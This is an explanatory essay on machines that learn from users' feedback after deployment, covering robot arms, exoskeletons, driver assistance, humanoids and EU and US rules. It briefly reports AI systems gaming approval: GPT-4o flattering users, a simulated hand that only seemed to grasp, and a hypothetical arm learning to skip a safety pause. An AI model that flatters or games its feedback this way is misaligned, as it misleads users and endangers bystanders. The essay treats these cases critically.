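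Taking over from the robot is much more demanding. HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations of each task, and OHP-RL starts with a small set from experts. *ReF-HIL* (2026) uses 20 successful demonstrations and corrections made with a 3D mouse. The results of all three come from people who could already operate the robot.

A robot may be able to learn from an untrained person who only moves it away from danger. Mo and colleagues repeated the sandbag task with an operator who moved the arm out of unsafe regions but did not guide it towards the goal. Their method still succeeded in 52% of trials, compared with 68% when the operator guided the arm well. A rival method that imitated the operator's movements more closely fell from 66% to 30%. Even with Mo and colleagues' method, somebody still has to steer the arm safely.

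Sheng and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to do without the steering. They compared several responses to a stalled robot in simulation. When the task was to strike a block with a hammer, a short script that moved the arm back to an earlier position raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points. A learned correction raised it by 13.5, and pausing alone made almost no difference. On three other tasks, neither the script nor the learned correction had a detectable benefit. Anyone could trigger such a retreat by pressing a button. But the experiments measured completed tasks, not injuries, and an arm that retreats automatically could drag a sleeve it has caught.

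A separate question is whether untrained people would press the button at the right moment. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in a virtual factory while a robot moved around them. One group could open a feedback window whenever they wanted and say whether the robot had kept enough distance. The other group was asked this after every third crate.

The people who received prompts gave more feedback, an average of nine answers each compared with five. But 93% of their answers were positive, compared with 78% in the other group. Unprompted feedback better matched people's answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. It may also have been more sensitive to how close the robot had come to hitting them, although the evidence for this was weak.

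The wording and timing of the prompts may explain part of the difference. The prompts appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, and the robot always stopped before a collision, so people could reasonably say the distance had been sufficient. The participants also worked at the research institute that ran the study, so they were not typical factory workers. Still, a company that asks people at fixed intervals whether they feel safe should not take a high score as evidence that they do.

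The review of the wider research gives no good estimate of how well an untrained supervisor would prevent accidents. Half of its 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the larger studies were not representative of the people who would use the robots. Only one study measured whether people felt safe, and only a few looked at robot behaviour such as collisions.

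Given what is known about each defence, a household robot should rely first on limits and simulation, which work without the householder. A learned veto can then remove many of the remaining dangers. The householder should also have a stop button, but the robot should rely on her only as the last defence against rare failures, and it should move slowly enough for her to use the button.

### People also learn by trial

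A natural objection is that this standard is too strict. Children fall over while learning to walk, and new drivers stall, brake too hard and scrape their cars. If society accepts such mistakes from people, it might seem unfair to demand that robots learn without them.

Human learners have several protections. A learner driver has a licensed driver in the next seat, a comparison that Saunders and colleagues make. Instructors often have their own brake pedal, and they usually choose an empty road or a car park for the first lesson. Toddlers are clumsy, but they are also slow, light and weak, so most of their falls and collisions do little damage. A robot arm, by contrast, has its full strength from the first day unless somebody limits it.

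People also learn from more than blame. Before their first driving lesson, learners already know what a car would do to a pedestrian. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who avoid certain substances even if no human has ever been exposed to them, because they can predict the effects. They suggest that programs able to predict the results of their actions could avoid harm in the same way.

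These protections correspond closely to the defences for robots: the car park to a simulation, a child's weakness to a force limit, and foresight to a learned veto. The comparison with people is therefore a good argument for letting robots learn by trial, provided they have similar protection. The driving instructor is the hardest protection to reproduce in a kitchen, because the householder sitting beside the robot arm cannot steer it the way an instructor can drive a car.

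## Machines that go on learning from their users

In *learning after deployment*, what happens while customers use a machine changes its policy. A robot arm, for example, can go on learning after its owner takes it home, much as a driver goes on learning without an instructor after passing the test.

The arm's policy can change in two ways. In learning on the spot, the arm adjusts its policy whenever the householder presses "good" or "bad", so her verdict affects its next movement. In learning by update, the policy stays fixed while the arm works. The arm sends recordings and verdicts to its maker, who retrains a copy, tests it and sends the new version to customers. The coding tool Cursor learns by update.

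The maker can test a new policy before releasing it to customers as an update, but when a machine learns on the spot, the changed policy is first tested in a customer's kitchen, with whoever is there.

Suppose a change introduces a fault that injures somebody once in every 10,000 hours of use on average. A hundred supervised arms running for 300 hours each would have a 95% chance of revealing it. One arm working two hours a day would need 41 years to build up the same 30,000 hours. If 10,000 arms each learn separately, they soon have 10,000 different policies, so testing one proves little about the rest.

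If the tests miss a fault in an update, the fault can reach every home at once. If it caused one injury per 10,000 hours of use, ten thousand robot arms working two hours a day would injure two people a day on average. The maker can reduce this risk by sending the update to a few homes first and keeping the old version ready to restore. The tests also have to measure something other than what users reward, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed when it made the model flatter users.

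A maker can also combine the two methods. The arm could learn on the spot which way the householder likes the handles to point, while its limits on speed and force change only through updates, if at all.

### What users notice

How far users' feedback can be trusted depends on what they can perceive while using the machine:

| Machine | What the user notices | What the user can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
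| Exoskeleton or artificial leg | Comfort, effort, a push that comes too early | Exact energy use, slow damage to joints |
| Driver assistance | Harsh braking, hesitation, an obvious mistake | A cyclist outside her view, a small loss of safety margin |
| Household robot | Speed, tidiness, broken cups | Grip force, near misses behind her back, worn parts |

### Exoskeletons and artificial legs

An ankle exoskeleton is a wearable motorised frame that pushes at each step. The best strength and timing of the push vary from person to person. In 2022 Ingraham, Remy and Rouse let 24 people, half of them new to exoskeletons, adjust both settings while walking. On average they found the settings they preferred in under two minutes. They chose nearly the same ones when they tried again, so their feedback was consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

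People wearing a device that helps them walk can feel that walking has become easier, but they can't tell by what percentage. Measuring their energy use offers an independent check. In 2017 Zhang, Collins and colleagues measured people's breathing while a program searched for the best pattern of pushes from such a device. With the pattern it found, walkers used about 24% less energy than when they wore the same device without any push.

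The setting a person prefers is not necessarily the one with which they use the least energy. In 2021 Clites, Rouse and colleagues gave people with a below-knee amputation a dial that changed the stiffness of an artificial ankle. The stiffness they preferred made their two legs move most alike, but it was not significantly related to how much energy they used. The group was small, so the study could have missed a weak relation. Laboratory sessions are also too short to show whether walking with the preferred setting for a year leads to more falls or sorer knees.

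The wearer of a device that learns from her preferences should make the final decision about what is comfortable. The device still needs limits set by someone else, particularly on how hard it may push.

### Drivers who take over

Driver-assistance software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains responsible. When the driver takes over, she is correcting the program in traffic. Tesla has said since 2019 that its customers' takeovers help it choose which recordings to train on. The company retrains the program and then sends out new software, so the program learns through updates.

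A takeover is ambiguous feedback. The driver may have seen a child about to run into the road, or she may have lost patience with a car that waited too long at a junction. If nine takeovers in ten came from impatience and the training treated them all alike, the car would mostly learn to hurry. Engineers can sort the recordings by cause, and presumably do. Cases where nobody took over are harder to interpret. If a driver lets the car roll through an empty junction, her not intervening counts as approval, whether or not she was paying attention.

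In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because a test version of its software could roll through an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour, though only when it detected nobody nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, judged that this increased the risk of a crash, and Tesla switched the feature off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crash or injury that the feature had caused.

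Engineers designed the recalled feature, so the recall isn't evidence that the cars learned a bad habit from customers, but it does show how attractive such a habit can be. Customers could choose a driving style called "assertive" that included rolling stops, and for most of them skipping the stop would have saved a few seconds every time with no visible harm.

NHTSA also investigated Autopilot, an older Tesla system, and by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024 it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how freely they could use it. Drivers asked to rate their comfort would mark down reminders to watch the road. This is an inference, since NHTSA's finding concerned the system's design, not a program trained on ratings.

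### Humanoids at home

Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Few of these are likely to do housework, since the same article describes home humanoids as prototypes and the more versatile robots as still "glitchy". Most robots at work are single-purpose industrial machines, of which there are about five million. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, expects robots to enter daily life within five to ten years.

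Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, published by Reuters in October 2026, describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to clean people's homes. The existence of a cleaning service, or the number of robots shipped, does not establish how much the robots do without help. For example, when 1X opened orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it said that its staff could remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

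Remote help complicates learning from criticism. If a member of staff steered the robot while it loaded the dishwasher, the householder's "good" judges that person's skill. The maker has to record who was in control at each moment, or the program may be credited with movements the staff member made.

There is also a safety argument for learning after deployment. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, presents the view of Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares AI training data. Cass argues that robots have to learn from every unexpected failure in homes, which contain children, pets, clutter and half-hidden objects in changing light. He puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to do this. His company sells such services, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound within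 limits. A robot with a fixed policy will repeat a dangerous mistake until somebody changes the policy. This supports collecting failures and correcting them through updates, but it gives no reason to let each robot rewrite its own precautions.

### The precaution that seldom matters

Suppose the arm pauses for three seconds before it swings past the kitchen door, in case somebody is coming through. The householder finds the pause irritating, and presses "good" after 60% of passes without it and 50% of passes with it. Without the pause, the arm hits somebody once in 20,000 passes.

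If the arm makes 20 passes a day, a collision happens about once in 1,000 days. She has a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 days. If she sees none, all her experience favours skipping the pause, so she isn't being careless.

Pooling the verdicts of 10,000 households doesn't solve the problem. Together their arms would hit about ten people a day, and each victim's household might press "bad". But skipping the pause gains an extra 0.1 "good" presses per pass, so 20,000 passes would bring 2,000 extra "good" presses and one "bad" press for a collision. A program that adds up the presses would keep skipping the pause unless a collision counted for more than 2,000 "good" presses.

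User feedback can also miss excessive force, wear and near misses. A robot arm that grips a cup too hard never drops it, and the grip looks the same as a gentle one until a handle snaps. Stopping fast saves time but wears out the brakes. If the arm nearly hits something behind the householder's back, her feedback won't reflect it, although the arm's sensors may have recorded it.

There is evidence for several steps in this argument. In the cases of the hearts on Meta's chatbot and the simulated hand that only seemed to hold an object, programs learned what earns approval at the expense of something the critics did not see or rate. The virtual factory experiment suggests how near misses can go unreported. Coroiu and colleagues think that people who received a prompt may have answered about the last few moments, even when earlier close passes had made them uneasy. Relying on people to volunteer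 feedback has a drawback too, because four of the 48 who completed the experiment gave none.

The last step, in which a household robot learns from its owner to drop a precaution such as a pause and then hurts somebody, is a plausible inference. A maker can easily guard against it by keeping the pause outside the part of the program that learns, so that the robot's arm can learn to do everything else faster without shortening the pause.

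### Accidents on record

Machines have already hurt people by doing the wrong thing in a rare situation. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but here it made her injuries worse. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

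At a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. The president of the city's chess federation told the news agency TASS that the boy had made his move before the robot had finished its own. It is foreseeable that a child will move too soon at a children's tournament, and a limit on the robot's grip force would have protected the boy whatever he did.

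Neither account gives learning from users' feedback as a cause. Cruise's recall dealt with how its engineers had designed the response to a collision, and the official in Moscow described a robot that relied on its opponent to wait. These accidents are evidence about rare situations and missing limits, which would also matter in a machine that learns.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, includes rules for machines that change. It replaces a 2006 directive, which is still in force in December 2026, and applies from 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI law in July 2026, did not change that date.

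The regulation refers to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their makers will have to meet several requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data about its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
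- The risk assessment before sale must cover hazards that the maker can foresee from the way the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

Another rule, for machinery in general, also covers the pause at the kitchen door. The design must prevent the machine or its operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the rule expressly includes the learning phase. The arm may therefore learn where the glasses go but not to skip the pause, however often the householder approves.

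The regulation requires makers first to eliminate hazards or reduce them as far as possible, then to add protective measures, and only then to warn users about the risks that remain. Makers therefore can't make up for a weak design by asking the user to keep watch. They must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

Stricter rules apply if the self-evolving part itself performs a safety function, such as detecting whether a person is in the way. An outside body must then take part in assessing it before sale, whereas the makers of most machines may do their own assessment.

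### Three open questions in the European rules

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers learned policies that stop changing before sale, as most in commercial machines do. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that it does, because the behaviour of these policies came from learning and can be hard to predict regardless of when the learning took place. Certifiers would get more work from this broad reading, which is a reason for some caution about Intertek's argument. The wording gives some support to a narrower reading, since the rule on risk assessment refers to an "intended evolution" during the machine's life, and a frozen policy does not evolve.

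Official guidance may settle the matter, though it will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had published four chapters of it by early November 2026, but the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

It is also unclear when a learned change makes an approved machine count as a different one. Under the regulation, a change is a *substantial modification* if the maker did not foresee or plan it, if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and if it requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls. A business that modifies a machine in this way takes on the maker's duties. An arm that gradually learns to move faster might not meet the definition, because the maker planned for it to learn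 and nobody has to fit a guard. The ban on hazardous changes would still apply, but nothing would automatically trigger a new assessment.

For the householder, the largest uncertainty is whether the regulation covers her arm. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, but it does not define a household appliance. A dishwasher clearly is one, but a lawyer could argue either way about a humanoid that empties the dishwasher. If the regulation does not apply, the EU's general product safety law can still cover risks that more specific rules leave out. That law lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider in judging whether it is safe.

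### Feedback loops in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a robot arm always puts cups at the front of the shelf, it will receive feedback only on cups at the front. Learning from that feedback may reinforce this placement, although nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

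This rule does not cover everything that can go wrong when a machine learns from its users. The householder who dislikes the pause is giving honest feedback, and her preference did not come from a biased output, so the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous changes fits her case better.

Under the AI Act, changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Other changes require a new assessment if they affect whether the system complies or alter its intended purpose.

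The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The requirements to carry over include the rule on feedback loops, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The AI Act's provision on planned changes is not on the list, so makers will have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification.

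There may therefore be a period between January 2027 and August 2028 when a self-evolving machine has to stay within its movement space but its maker has no duty under these two laws to address feedback loops.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A system intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance does not perform a safety function, and a program that learns to put cups away faster seems to fit that description. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, so a program that controls a strong robot arm near a child could well count as a safety component.

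### Standards for robots near people

Laws of this kind set goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. ISO 10218-2, an international standard for industrial robots, requires robots that work beside people to have built-in protection such as limits on power and force, as Coroiu and colleagues note. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including those that do chores and those worn on the body. Both standards depend on a hazard assessment, so a change in behaviour that affects those hazards means reviewing the assessment. A maker can manage this when it sends out an update twice a year, but hardly when the arm changes its behaviour after every cup.

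Humanoids are also difficult to fit into standards because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The usual safe response to danger is to stop the machine and cut the power to its motors, and the Machinery Regulation normally requires the power to be cut after a stop. In 2025 a working group was drafting a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

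In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that key safety standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer with standards or software security. Koetsier reports that standards for humanoids working without fences are far from ready, although several companies expect to deploy such robots within 18 months.

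### Approving changes in advance

The United States has a more developed procedure for medical devices that change. Since December 2022, its law has allowed the maker of a device to submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. A change that goes beyond the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application.

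Guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024 recommends a three-part plan for changes to devices that use AI. In it, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan can include changes that a device makes automatically and changes that differ between patients' devices.

Powered exoskeletons used for rehabilitation are medical devices in the United States, so this procedure could suit one that learns from its wearer. The maker might propose letting the device shift the timing of its push by up to 3% of a step and vary the strength within a fixed range. The maker would have to show that every combination of timing and strength within those limits is safe, and specify what the device does if a sensor fails. The wearer could then adjust the push within the limits as often as she liked. The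 FDA would have nothing specific to test if the plan were only to follow her preferences.

Carmakers, by contrast, certify for themselves that a new model meets US federal safety standards, and they don't need NHTSA's approval before sending out new driving software. The regulator can demand a recall if it finds a safety defect, which is how it dealt with the rolling stops after the software was already on the road.
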